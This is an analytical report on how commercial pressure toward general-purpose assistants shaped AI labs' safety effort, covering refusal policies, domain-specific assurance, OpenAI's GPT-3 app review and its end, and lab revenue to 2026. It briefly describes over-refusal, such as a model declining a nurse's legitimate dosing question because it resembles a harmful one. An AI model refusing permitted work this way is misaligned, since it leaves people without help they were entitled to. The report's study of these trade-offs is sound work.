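# How commercial pressure toward general-purpose AI has shaped where labs put safety effort

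## Two ways to make an AI product safe

A general-purpose assistant is an AI product that people can use for any task, such as drafting a letter, fixing code or asking about a rash. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to reply to whatever someone types. Labs are the companies that train the leading models. Specialised vendors sell AI for one professional field, such as medicine or law, and often build it on a model they rent from a lab.

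Labs sell assistants directly to people, and they also sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send text to a model and get text back. In this report, a "deployer" is a business or developer that builds a lab's model into its own product. Someone who types a question into a clinic's chat window may therefore be using a lab's model without knowing it, under instructions from the deployer that they can't see. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, instead defines a deployer as any organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as the clinic, and calls the firm that built the model into the product a "downstream provider".

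A lab that calls its assistant safe can point to rules on what the model will decline to do. A company selling software to hospitals is more likely to need evidence that the software does one job well enough. These two approaches are easy to confuse, so it helps to distinguish them before asking whether the money in general-purpose products drew labs toward rules and away from that kind of evidence.

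### Refusal policies

A refusal policy is the set of rules on which requests a model declines or answers only in part, whatever the product. A lab trains some of these rules into the model and enforces others with filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, is a detailed public example. It ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest. They are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to create biological weapons, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the deployer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. The model should do what deployers and users ask unless the request falls into a category that calls for refusal or a "safe completion", meaning a limited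 answer.

These rules have to work with very little information. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the conversation. It rarely has information about the user's full situation, how the answer will be used, or safeguards outside the model.

That constraint is also why refusal rules suit a general product. A lab can write them once for everybody, and testers can check them by sending the model awkward prompts and grading the replies. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. A good score on such tests is real evidence that the model follows its rules, but it doesn't show whether the answers the rules permit are any good. Rules can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For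 example, it might refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a drug would kill a patient.

### Domain-specific assurance

Domain-specific assurance is evidence that a product is safe enough for one defined use, measured against a standard set for that use. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries write up this evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It quotes a standard definition that requires the argument to show a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", so the argument can't be made without specifying both. The work continues from the start of development until the product is retired, and testing before launch is only part of it. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made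 throughout the process rather than because test flights succeeded.

Assurance therefore starts from intended use, the maker's statement of what a product is for, whom it is for and in what setting it will be used. Medical device law depends on intended use, though a maker cannot settle the matter with a disclaimer. In the US, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines intended use by "objective intent". Advertising, product design and the circumstances of distribution can all be evidence of that intent. The EU's AI Act has a similar concept, "intended purpose", which also covers what the provider writes in its sales material. The Act describes a general-purpose AI system as one that can serve a variety of purposes, and it is hard to see how a maker would write a precise intended use for such a system.

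Good evidence about one use doesn't carry over to another. A product that triages chest pain well for adults who phone a Dutch clinic may do badly with children, in another language, or after the lab replaces the underlying model. Collecting more triage data also won't stop someone from asking the same model for help with a poison.

### A user with chest tightness

Suppose a user types that her chest has felt tight since lunch and asks whether she should go to hospital.

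Under a refusal policy, somebody has to decide whether the rules allow the request and what form the answer may take. This request is plainly allowed. The Model Spec's rule for answering medical, legal and financial questions is to give the user information, leave definitive advice to a licensed professional, and add a short disclaimer or a suggestion to seek qualified help. OpenAI's example is a user who gets dizzy on standing up. The approved reply explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, lists some triggers and says when to see a doctor. The reply marked as a violation reads, in full, "You have orthostatic hypotension", the medical name for the same drop in blood pressure. Both replies point to the same condition, but the second states it as a definite diagnosis. By analogy, an acceptable answer about chest tightness would list possible causes, from a strained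 muscle to a heart attack, and say which signs call for an ambulance. A deployer can explicitly override this rule, as a hospital might want to.

The Spec does cover mistakes as well as disobedience. It lists "execution errors", such as an incorrect medication dose, as a separate risk. Its remedies for these errors are general, such as avoiding factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty.

Assurance focuses on how often people like her end up at the right level of care, and how many errors of each kind are acceptable, more than on any single reply. Doctors have worked on this problem for years, because clinics have to assess chest pain over the telephone. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, followed 280 people who called an out-of-hours clinic in the Dutch town of Alkmaar. Within six weeks, 36 of them had died or needed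 hospital treatment for something urgent. The clinic's protocol had marked 35 of the 36 as urgent, but also 196 people who had no such event, or 70% of everyone in the analysis. A revised protocol that came into use in October 2024 would have marked far fewer people as urgent but missed 22 of the 36, although Manten and colleagues had to reconstruct its results from incomplete records.

Someone has to decide which of those results is acceptable. The benchmark that Manten and colleagues use allows a missed-diagnosis rate of at most 1%, and at most 25 to 50 needless referrals for each case of acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. They cite *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 313 Dutch GPs. About 70% of the GPs would accept a miss rate between 0.1% and 1% in patients without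 typical symptoms. Harskamp and colleagues thought this was too much to ask because, they wrote, a doctor using clinical judgement alone could get below 1% only by referring virtually everyone. They added that science cannot settle the right ratio, and that people outside medicine should have a say in it.

Even "miss rate" can mean two things. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, a study from February 2026, tested software that takes a history from patients with chest pain and calculates their risk scores. The scores identified between 91% and 97% of the patients who went on to have a major cardiac event, so they missed three to nine in every hundred. Among the patients whom the two best scores labelled low risk, fewer than 1% had an event, which meets the usual standard. The figures differ because the first counts misses as a share of patients who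 had an event, and the second as a share of patients labelled low risk. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome. A tool that correctly labels half of the other 950 low risk could also wrongly label four of the 50 low risk. It would miss 8% of the people with the syndrome, but its miss rate among those it labelled low risk would still be under 1%.

Researchers can run tests of this sort on assistants too. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature for consumers, on written cases. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. All 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, so the rate may not apply to other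 emergencies. In four textbook emergencies, including a tear in the main artery from the heart, it never recommended too little urgency. A November 2026 study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested newer models on respiratory questions. On the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency four times, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight times and Grok 4.1 eleven times. The cases differ too much for the two studies to measure progress, and neither gives a miss rate for chest pain.

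A reply can comply fully with a rule about disclaimers and still advise someone with a severe asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow. Disclaimers also don't change how people use the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people still use health assistants for triage despite disclaimers that they are not for diagnosis.

### Four claims and their rivals

The thesis that commercial pressure shifted the labs' safety effort consists of four linked claims, and each requires its own evidence.

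1. Commercial pressure favoured general products. When OpenAI (2020) launched its API, it contrasted the product with AI systems "designed for one use-case". It wrote that the API, besides bringing in revenue, had pushed the company to sharpen its focus on general-purpose technology. That is unusually direct evidence, though it comes from one company at one moment. The claim would look weaker if labs had settled on generality before they had anything to sell.
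2. Generality makes it impractical to check each use. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it found the eventual uses of its models hard to predict. It was then still reviewing every application before launch, and for a time it barred open-ended chatbots. But a lab need not check every use. If a few uses carry most of the danger, it could check those, and health would be an obvious place to start.
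3. Labs therefore relied on model-wide refusals. The word to test here is "therefore". Refusal rules may have grown for reasons that have nothing to do with the number of uses.
4. Domain-specific assurance shrank, or passed to others. It can only have shrunk if the labs once did a fair amount of it. If they never did, deployers and specialised vendors may have been carrying the work from the start.

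Even if events did happen in this order, commercial pressure might not have caused them. The most serious alternative explanation is probably concern about catastrophic risk. A lab that fears its model could help someone build a biological weapon wants the model to refuse in every product, even if it gives the product away. OpenAI lists catastrophic risks among the reasons for its root rules. The same concern has shaped what labs took from safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both brought safety cases into their safety frameworks, and find that the research behind this often focuses on catastrophic dangers and mainly tries to show that a finished model lacks dangerous abilities. Concern about catastrophic risk can explain all of this without a sales motive, but it doesn't explain a rule about dizziness.

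Regulation could produce much the same pattern. If a product's legal duties depend on its intended use, a lab has a reason to call its assistant general and to keep it from giving diagnoses. Publishing strong evidence that the assistant handles questions about chest pain well might even make the lab appear to be selling a medical device.

Fear of bad publicity also gives companies a reason to spend on refusals. OpenAI lists protection from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals of the Model Spec. A screenshot of a model explaining how to make a bomb spreads quickly, while a slightly higher rate of missed heart attacks may go unnoticed for years. This fear is arguably a commercial pressure too, but a company with a single narrow product would also feel it, so it differs from the pull toward general products.

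The last rival explanation is that labs converged on general models for technical reasons and built products around them afterward. Perhaps one large model turned out to do many jobs that had each needed its own system. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the model behind its API, before it had the API to sell.

These explanations overlap, and the order of events will only sometimes distinguish them. Comparing the labs with specialised vendors may help more. Those vendors need revenue as badly as the labs do, and many of them use the same models. If they do much more assurance, neither the need for money nor the underlying technology can by itself explain why the labs do less. The difference would have to come from what each company sells and what its customers and regulators demand.

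### What outsiders can see of safety effort

Labs generally do not publish how much time or money they spend on each kind of safety work. Outsiders have to infer it, mainly from published policies and research, the tests that labs report, and what they can learn about staffing.

Policies are the easiest evidence to read and perhaps the easiest to read too much into. OpenAI says that its Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also has monitoring and other layers of protection. The company also writes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 revision that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, so conclusions drawn from the October 2025 version may not apply to later ones. A detailed rule on medical advice is good evidence that people at the lab thought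 about the subject, but much weaker evidence of how many of them did, or for how long.

Published research over-represents work that a company is free to share. A lab could spend months helping a hospital test a product and publish nothing about it. System cards, the reports on safety tests and safeguards that labs publish with new models, reflect the daily work more closely, but the lab chooses which tests to report. Scoring whether a model followed a rule is also much easier than finding out what happened to a patient. Staffing is even less clear. The public can see team names and job advertisements, but not how a doctor on contract divides her time between writing rules and measuring errors.

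The proxies are also biased toward work that labs do centrally and in public, such as writing refusal rules. They tend to miss what a deployer does privately for one product, so some of any apparent decline in assurance may be work that has moved to deployers.

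## How OpenAI approved uses of GPT-3 one by one, then stopped, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 and most of 2021, a developer who wanted to sell a product built on GPT-3 needed OpenAI's approval twice. The first approval was for access to the API, which had a waitlist. By September 2020, three months after launch, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications. The second approval came when the developer had a working product to offer customers. OpenAI staff reviewed the product and decided whether it could go live. If OpenAI ever did domain-specific assurance on its customers' products, it would have done so during this second review.

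### What reviewers wanted to know

The check was mandatory. Reviewers asked questions such as whether OpenAI currently supported this kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. OpenAI gave these examples in the questions and answers attached to its launch announcement, which it last updated in September 2020.

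OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It was more comfortable with constrained applications, and it named several constraints that could make a product safer: human review of the output, restrictions on who can use the product, content filters, caps on input and output length, active monitoring, and limits on topic. A tool that turns a shop's stock list into product descriptions would presumably have been easier to get approved than one that accepts any prompt.

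Part of OpenAI's reasoning for approving uses one by one resembled a safety engineer's. OpenAI wrote that bias problems arise from the interaction between a system and the context in which someone deploys it, and it aimed to understand the API's potential harms "in each context of use".

OpenAI's application form asked developers who their customers were, how much text a user could enter, how much the model could return, and what they were doing to reduce risk. Developers also had to submit a video of the product, at most two minutes per feature, in which they tried several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. They needed to share only a few examples of the prompts their software sent to the model, and didn't have to analyse them in depth. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

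OpenAI's review covered even very small products. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), an unofficial guide for developers, explained that OpenAI judged every app case by case, so the only way to be sure of approval was to apply. According to *Going live*, another part of the book, OpenAI considered an application live if it served the model's output to more than five people, including colleagues. If a developer launched without approval, OpenAI could cut them off immediately and without warning. New features also needed approval, according to *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, an undated guide by Garg, another developer.

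In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer preparing to apply, jkane, asked whether safety was the main test for approval and whether a high-level summary of the system would be enough. Another user, rosiecam, who wrote that she had recently joined OpenAI to work on this side of the API, answered yes to both. She added that staff wanted to help people get approved and tried to give feedback even when they turned a request down. Another developer hoped to get approval as soon as possible and improve some aspects later, because time spent satisfying every concern might be time spent on a product nobody wanted.

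### Which uses OpenAI ruled in and out

OpenAI published use-case guidelines so that developers could guess in advance whether it would approve their apps. The sample app in *Exploring GPT-3* answers questions only from a file of answers the developer supplied. Because of this limited scope, it fell under OpenAI's heading "Almost-always approvable".

Garg's list of uses that OpenAI did not allow includes bots that post generated text straight to social media, apps that produce political output, apps that recreate the API for people without their own access, and apps intended to give medical or legal advice. The list is secondhand, but the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) supports part of it. In a February 2021 entry, OpenAI clarified that tweet and Instagram generators were not allowed. OpenAI also had a guideline against applications that mislead users into believing a human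 wrote the responses, according to a reply to Harish in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*

Chatbots were the most contested category. In the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that the limits seemed arbitrary and that rule changes had disallowed an application halfway through development. Someone writing as "we", apparently for OpenAI, replied and quoted the company's documentation on risk. The documentation warned of discriminatory output, distress to individuals, incitement to violence, and injury or damage if a developer connected the model to machinery. It also warned of false health information, such as a wrong answer to a user asking whether they are having a medical emergency and should seek care.

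OpenAI had described in writing a case like that of the woman with the tight chest, the same kind of mistake that Ramaswamy and colleagues would later measure in ChatGPT Health. In the GPT-3 years, it responded by narrowing the product. OpenAI explained in its reply that the guidelines reduced such risks by, for example, limiting chatbots to a clear business or user-value purpose. A bot that only discusses parcel deliveries is unlikely to give advice about chest pain, so nobody needs to test how good that advice would be.

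Not all the developers in the thread were persuaded. One pointed out that a false statement by a character in a game misleads nobody, and suspected that OpenAI had banned "non-platonic" conversation simply to avoid bad publicity. This is a customer's guess about motive, but a plausible one. Another developer had built a general chatbot to experiment with, left the content filters off, and asked it whether it was racist to use a particular racist word. The bot said no, and the developer concluded that OpenAI might have a point.

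OpenAI did promote a conversational product in which Lucy, the heroine of an animated virtual-reality story, used dialogue from GPT-3 to hold natural conversations with people, and it published an endorsement from the studio behind her. Lucy may have been acceptable because she belonged to one story and one company, but OpenAI did not publish the conditions it set. The preference for bounded chat has outlasted the review. Databricks' *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* obliges customers who use OpenAI's models through the Databricks data platform to keep their chat applications "grounded or topical", so that users can't ask the model for just anything.

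### Project December

The game designer Jason Rohrer tested those limits more or less by accident. In 2020 he built Project December, a website where people paid to chat with artificial personalities, including a friendly one called Samantha. Users could create their own by writing an introductory paragraph and one sample line of speech. The replies came from GPT-3 or its weaker predecessor, GPT-2. One user, Joshua, created a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. The *San Francisco Chronicle* reported his story in July 2021.

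The project was a very open-ended use of GPT-3. Rohrer told CodeNewbie, a podcast for programmers, that it had only been possible because OpenAI hadn't noticed it. So the review hadn't caught it. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), Rohrer contacted OpenAI himself because he needed more capacity after the publicity. Days after the article ran, OpenAI raised concerns that people could train their bots to be racist or overtly sexual.

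Under the terms OpenAI offered, Rohrer would install an automated monitoring tool. He said on the podcast that it would record everyone's conversations and flag some of them. He refused because he thought this was a gross violation of his users' privacy. On 1 September 2021 he announced that he had received "Samantha's death sentence" by email. Ten days later, as Gadgets 360 (2021) reported, he accused OpenAI of searching every customer's prompts for the name Samantha and closing the accounts that matched. OpenAI didn't answer press questions at the time, so nearly all of this account comes from Rohrer.

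Rohrer's account of OpenAI's fears is still useful, because he thought they were silly and had no reason to flatter the company. He said one of its main worries was that someone would ask the AI for advice and then follow it. OpenAI's examples were a bot encouraging a depressed user to commit suicide and a bot telling an undecided voter how to vote. Neither is a catastrophic risk, so concern about such risks doesn't explain OpenAI's strictness about chatbots in 2021.

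In the settlement it proposed, OpenAI was apparently willing to let some version of Rohrer's product continue if software monitored the conversations. It did not ask him to show that Samantha gave sound advice to people in distress. Within fourteen months, OpenAI would be treating most of its customers the same way.

### Whether the review was ever assurance

OpenAI required developers to define the use of their product, which is more than it asks of most developers today. Domain-specific assurance also needs a standard and evidence, and OpenAI's process was much weaker on both.

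Tingiris quotes OpenAI's definition of safety as "Freedom from conditions that can cause physical, psychological, or social harm to people". This standard was too general to measure a product against in the way that the Dutch researchers measured their telephone protocols. OpenAI judged applications on a written description and a short video. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train* reports a spokesperson saying in 2023 that developers had waited in a queue for approval of their "app idea in concept". This slightly understates the process, which required a working demonstration.

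A travel insurer, for example, might have applied with an app like Tingiris's to answer customers' questions from a file of policy terms. The video could have shown a reviewer that the app stayed on topic and handled an insult, but not how often it picked the wrong paragraph and told a skier that the policy covered a broken leg when it didn't. The form let developers describe any data they collected on the quality and safety of outputs, as one of several possible safeguards, but it set no maximum error rate.

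*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI's March 2022 review of its first two years of selling access to GPT-3, describes a pilot with a small number of customers to find out when OpenAI could safely let them generate long texts. This empirical study measured whether outputs violated OpenAI's policies, but a text can be wrong without violating any of them. The changelog also lists "detailed case-by-case requirements" from March 2021, so OpenAI may have demanded more of some products than the form suggests.

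OpenAI seems to have rejected all advice products in medicine and law, the fields where others had already worked out what good evidence looks like. This was probably wise. Rohrer said on the podcast that a model of this kind might start a sensible recipe for banana cream pie and end by telling the cook to grind up a mouse. A clinical study wasn't needed to conclude that such a model shouldn't triage patients. But rejecting a whole product is closer to a refusal policy than to assurance, because no one has to ask how well the product would perform.

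These years offer little support for the fourth claim of the thesis, that domain-specific assurance shrank, because OpenAI had not been doing much of it. The company did have a fairly complete picture of what its customers intended to build, who would use it and what could go wrong, and any serious assurance would have had to start with that information.

### How OpenAI dismantled the review

OpenAI phased out case-by-case approval over about a year. The dates below come from its changelog, except the date the waitlist ended, which comes from a separate announcement (OpenAI, 2021).

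| Date | What OpenAI changed | What a developer still had to do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2021 | Added content guidelines and renamed the "Use case guidelines" the "Usage guidelines" | Get off the waitlist, then get approval |
| 18 November 2021 | Ended the waitlist | Get approval |
| 25 October 2022 | Stopped making developers wait for approval | Submit the app and follow the policies |
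| 9 November 2022 | Stopped requiring developers to register their apps | Follow the policies |
| 15 February 2023 | Merged its use-case and content policies | Follow the merged policy |

The November 2021 change was arguably the most important, though it looks minor. OpenAI now prohibited nine categories of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political content, spam, deception and malware. Unlike use-case guidelines, which cover products, content guidelines cover the text itself, whichever product it appears in.

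None of the nine entries mentions medicine or law, though the one on self-harm touches on health and the ban on adult content makes an exception for sex education and wellness. The rules didn't cover a mistake by the model, such as a wrong answer about chest pain. OpenAI defined deception as false or misleading content, but its examples were fraud and disinformation, and the rules only prohibited *knowingly* generating such content or allowing others to. OpenAI had not necessarily stopped caring about medical advice, since the use-case rules continued alongside the new list until 2023 and reviewers were still checking products before launch.

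One practical advantage of the content rules was that software could help enforce them. A filter could check every product for sexual content at once, but in 2021 no filter could determine whether a law firm's intake form was fit for its purpose. OpenAI offered developers a free content filter and was testing filters for particular categories with some customers. It said openly that it banned adult content, among other types, because its system couldn't yet reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable use, and that it intended to relax some of these bans as the system improved.

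OpenAI kept revising its use-specific rules in the first half of 2022. It simplified its guidelines on copywriting and article writing in January, reorganised the review process as "App Review" in March, and in June rearranged the guidelines into categories of applications, each with its own requirements. The company was therefore still working out what to require of different kinds of product less than five months before it stopped holding up launches for review. The June change is evidence against the view that OpenAI had planned since 2021 to abandon the approach.

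In October 2022 OpenAI moved to what it called an outcomes-based approach, which let developers launch as soon as they had submitted their app. Posters in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* recalled long delays and liked the speed. But one was wary of spending months on an app only to discover after release that they had misunderstood the rules, and another wanted some kind of approval in principle before launch. The earlier review had some commercial value for these customers, because OpenAI's approval made it safer to invest in the product.

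Two weeks later OpenAI stopped asking developers to register. It would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. The merged policy of February 2023 still addressed particular fields, with more specific guidance on what OpenAI disallowed in industries it considered high-risk, but customers had to apply these prohibitions themselves. Under the 2026 usage policies, OpenAI again approves individual uses in a few cases, such as national security work.

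### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI publicised the change on 1 March 2023, almost four months after the changelog entry. Its spokesperson gave TechCrunch two reasons: monitoring had "significantly improved" over the previous year, and "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process".

The high approval rate is weaker evidence than it seems that the review was redundant. OpenAI published its guidelines, and writers like Garg advised developers to read them first to avoid wasting time on something the company would never approve. People with a medical advice app, for example, had little reason to apply. Those who applied and failed could get feedback, fix the product and try again, so even a review that worked perfectly would have approved nearly everyone by the end. To show that the review was redundant, OpenAI would have had to say how many products changed because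 of it, and it published no such figure.

The argument about monitoring is better. By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, and it had not prepared for much of what they were doing. It had concentrated on disinformation, but it also found spam promotions for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Developers are unlikely to disclose such uses on an application form, and in many cases the culprit may have been an end user the developer had never met. Monitoring traffic can catch misuse of this kind, which a check before launch would mostly miss.

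OpenAI had also learned from the pilot on long texts that capping the length of outputs, one of its favourite constraints, had little effect on policy violations. It had introduced the caps because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, but it came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater danger. This is a good reason to drop the caps, but not a reason to stop restricting a product's topic or keeping a human in the loop, the constraints that did most to keep a model away from subjects such as chest pain.

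OpenAI's confidence in 2023 is in some tension with what it wrote a year earlier in *Lessons learned*, that it was difficult to classify individual outputs reliably and harder still to measure their social impact across the whole API. The tools may have improved enough in the meantime to explain the change, but OpenAI didn't publish the evidence. It also claimed only that the new system could detect misuse, not that it could detect bad advice given in good faith.

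OpenAI was also fairly open about its commercial motive. The March 2022 post says the company wanted safety requirements that would reduce risk while "minimizing excessive friction" for developers. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the end of pre-launch review among changes made after six months of collecting customers' feedback, and said better automated monitoring had made it possible. Six months before March 2023 was September 2022, just before OpenAI began to phase out the review. In a tweet reproduced by Gizmodo (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the end of the review and more "developer-friendly" terms in the same sentence. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told TechCrunch that one of OpenAI's biggest concerns had been how to become "super friendly to developers". TechCrunch noted that automation would let OpenAI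 approve more apps, and that the company was under growing pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment.

These motives are compatible. Better monitoring allowed OpenAI to drop the review, and the wish for more customers gave it a reason to do so. The documents don't show whether OpenAI would have kept the review if it had not reduced sales.

There is also some evidence on the other side, since OpenAI accepted slower growth for well over a year. Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, told Voicebot (*OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist*, 2021) that everybody had wanted to try the model in the summer of 2020 and that OpenAI had "intentionally stunted growth by withholding it". He meant this as praise. A company that cared only about revenue would hardly have kept tens of thousands of would-be customers waiting, although OpenAI may also have been short of computing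 capacity.

Developers who disliked the rules could sometimes use other models. GPT-2 was already free to download. By the time of the podcast, Rohrer had also connected Project December to GPT-J, a model that the research group EleutherAI had released openly as a rival to GPT-3. These models were weaker, and losing one game designer can't have worried OpenAI much. But developers could use them without anyone's approval, which gave OpenAI a reason not to make its review more demanding by requiring proper evidence about each use.

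A more important reason, probably, is that improving the model brought OpenAI more commercial benefit than reviewing products did. Reviewing products takes staff time for every customer and delays each one. Improving the model is expensive too, but each improvement reaches all the products at once, and some improvements attract customers. *Lessons learned* gives the example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow users' intentions. The company developed it as research on long-term safety, with no commercial purpose in mind, but developers overwhelmingly preferred it, partly because it was less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text. The advantage of improving the model would matter far less to a company with one application to check, but OpenAI had thousands of customers building everything from tutoring tools to adventure games, so it had a strong reason to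 put its effort into the model.

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, three weeks after OpenAI stopped registering applications. OpenAI did not connect the two events in its changelog or later explanations, and the feedback from developers is enough to explain the timing. But it would have been awkward to keep asking outside developers how open-ended their chatbots were while offering one to the public. ChatGPT also had no outside deployer for OpenAI to question about purpose, safeguards or end users, so the company had to build any limits it wanted into the product itself, mainly by adding filters and training the model to refuse.

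## Why the labs chose one general product, 2022 to 2026

Four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI was aiming for general AI before it had anything to sell, and it once worried that selling products would interfere with that goal. Commercial pressure therefore may not fully explain why the labs chose a general product.

### The aim came before the products

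OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, two years before its API. The Charter commits the company to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by the technology site TechTalks, that the most obvious way to cover its computing costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI planned to license some of its technology instead.

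In 2019, OpenAI expected commercial pressure to pull it away from general AI. This fear was reasonable, because a company that depends on revenue from a specialized product, such as software for answering customer complaints, has to focus on that product. The API avoided this problem by selling access to the general model and leaving specialized uses to customers. This is probably why OpenAI could report in 2020 that the API had sharpened its focus on general-purpose technology. In the same announcement, OpenAI described commercial products as one way to get enough funding for its work on AGI.

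Statements about a mission help a company recruit staff and raise money, so they deserve some suspicion. The 2019 remark is more credible than most because OpenAI was telling the public, including investors, that it saw products as a distraction. That is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI chose generality because it sold well. Commercial pressure may still have reinforced the choice, since OpenAI picked a way of earning money that rewarded general models, and every new customer gave it another reason to continue.

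Anthropic's research and commercial motives are harder to separate. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) says the filing's core business plan is to have AI help build its own successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that is right, its research and commercial goals are nearly the same.

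### The super assistant

The best evidence of OpenAI's commercial thinking after ChatGPT is an internal paper from late 2024, "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy". A redacted version became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google.

The paper describes a "super-assistant" with "T-shaped skills". According to the longest published passage, in 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone*, the broad part of the T is tedious daily tasks such as finding a home, contacting a lawyer, joining a gym or sending emails. The deep part is expertise in things most people find impossible, starting with coding. The assistant should help with any task that a smart and trustworthy person with a computer could do.

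The paper gives largely commercial reasons for this breadth. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* reports that OpenAI wanted to increase daily use and make ChatGPT people's way into the internet. OpenAI saw Claude, Gemini and Copilot as its immediate rivals, and search engines, browsers and even conversations with real people as longer-term ones. A product that competes with all of those can't serve only one profession. OpenAI also planned to build two "moats", or defences against competitors, but the details of how are redacted in the court's version.

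Some of the paper better fits a technical explanation, in which OpenAI broadened the product because its models had improved. It says that OpenAI's newest reasoning models were "finally smart enough to reliably perform agentic tasks", meaning tasks in which the model takes actions itself. ChatGPT's head of product, Nick Turley, testified in April 2025 that the super assistant was aspirational for now, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025).

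The paper also put off making money from new features until the second half of 2025 and listed "We don't rely on ads" as an advantage. OpenAI gave up that advantage when it began selling ads in ChatGPT. By early December 2026, those ads were earning at an annual rate of $3 billion after a Cyber Monday spike, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Advertising pays best when many people use a product often and for many things, so it gives OpenAI another reason to keep ChatGPT broad.

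### Who pays for it

In August 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses supplied most of the company's revenue. OpenAI had begun the year with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. The company had not expected the two shares to be equal until the end of the year.

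In November she put the split at half and half and said business revenue had doubled in one quarter, as 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) reports. The two statements don't quite agree, and she may have been rounding or describing different periods. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that total revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. If half of the $10 billion came from businesses and that half had doubled, businesses accounted for about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase.

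The consumer side was growing too, adding more revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Mills also put OpenAI's annualised revenue at almost $70 billion in late September, but OpenAI later told investors it was roughly $50 billion at the end of that month, so her figures may be calculated differently.

Anthropic depends much more on business customers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts their share at 80% and says Anthropic has stayed out of image generators, AI browsers and shopping tools. EMARKETER expected 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT.

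Anthropic's accounts divide revenue by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. These figures don't separate businesses from consumers, because companies also buy subscriptions, and they don't isolate developers who build products on the API. Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter, but Dina warns against comparing this directly with OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners.

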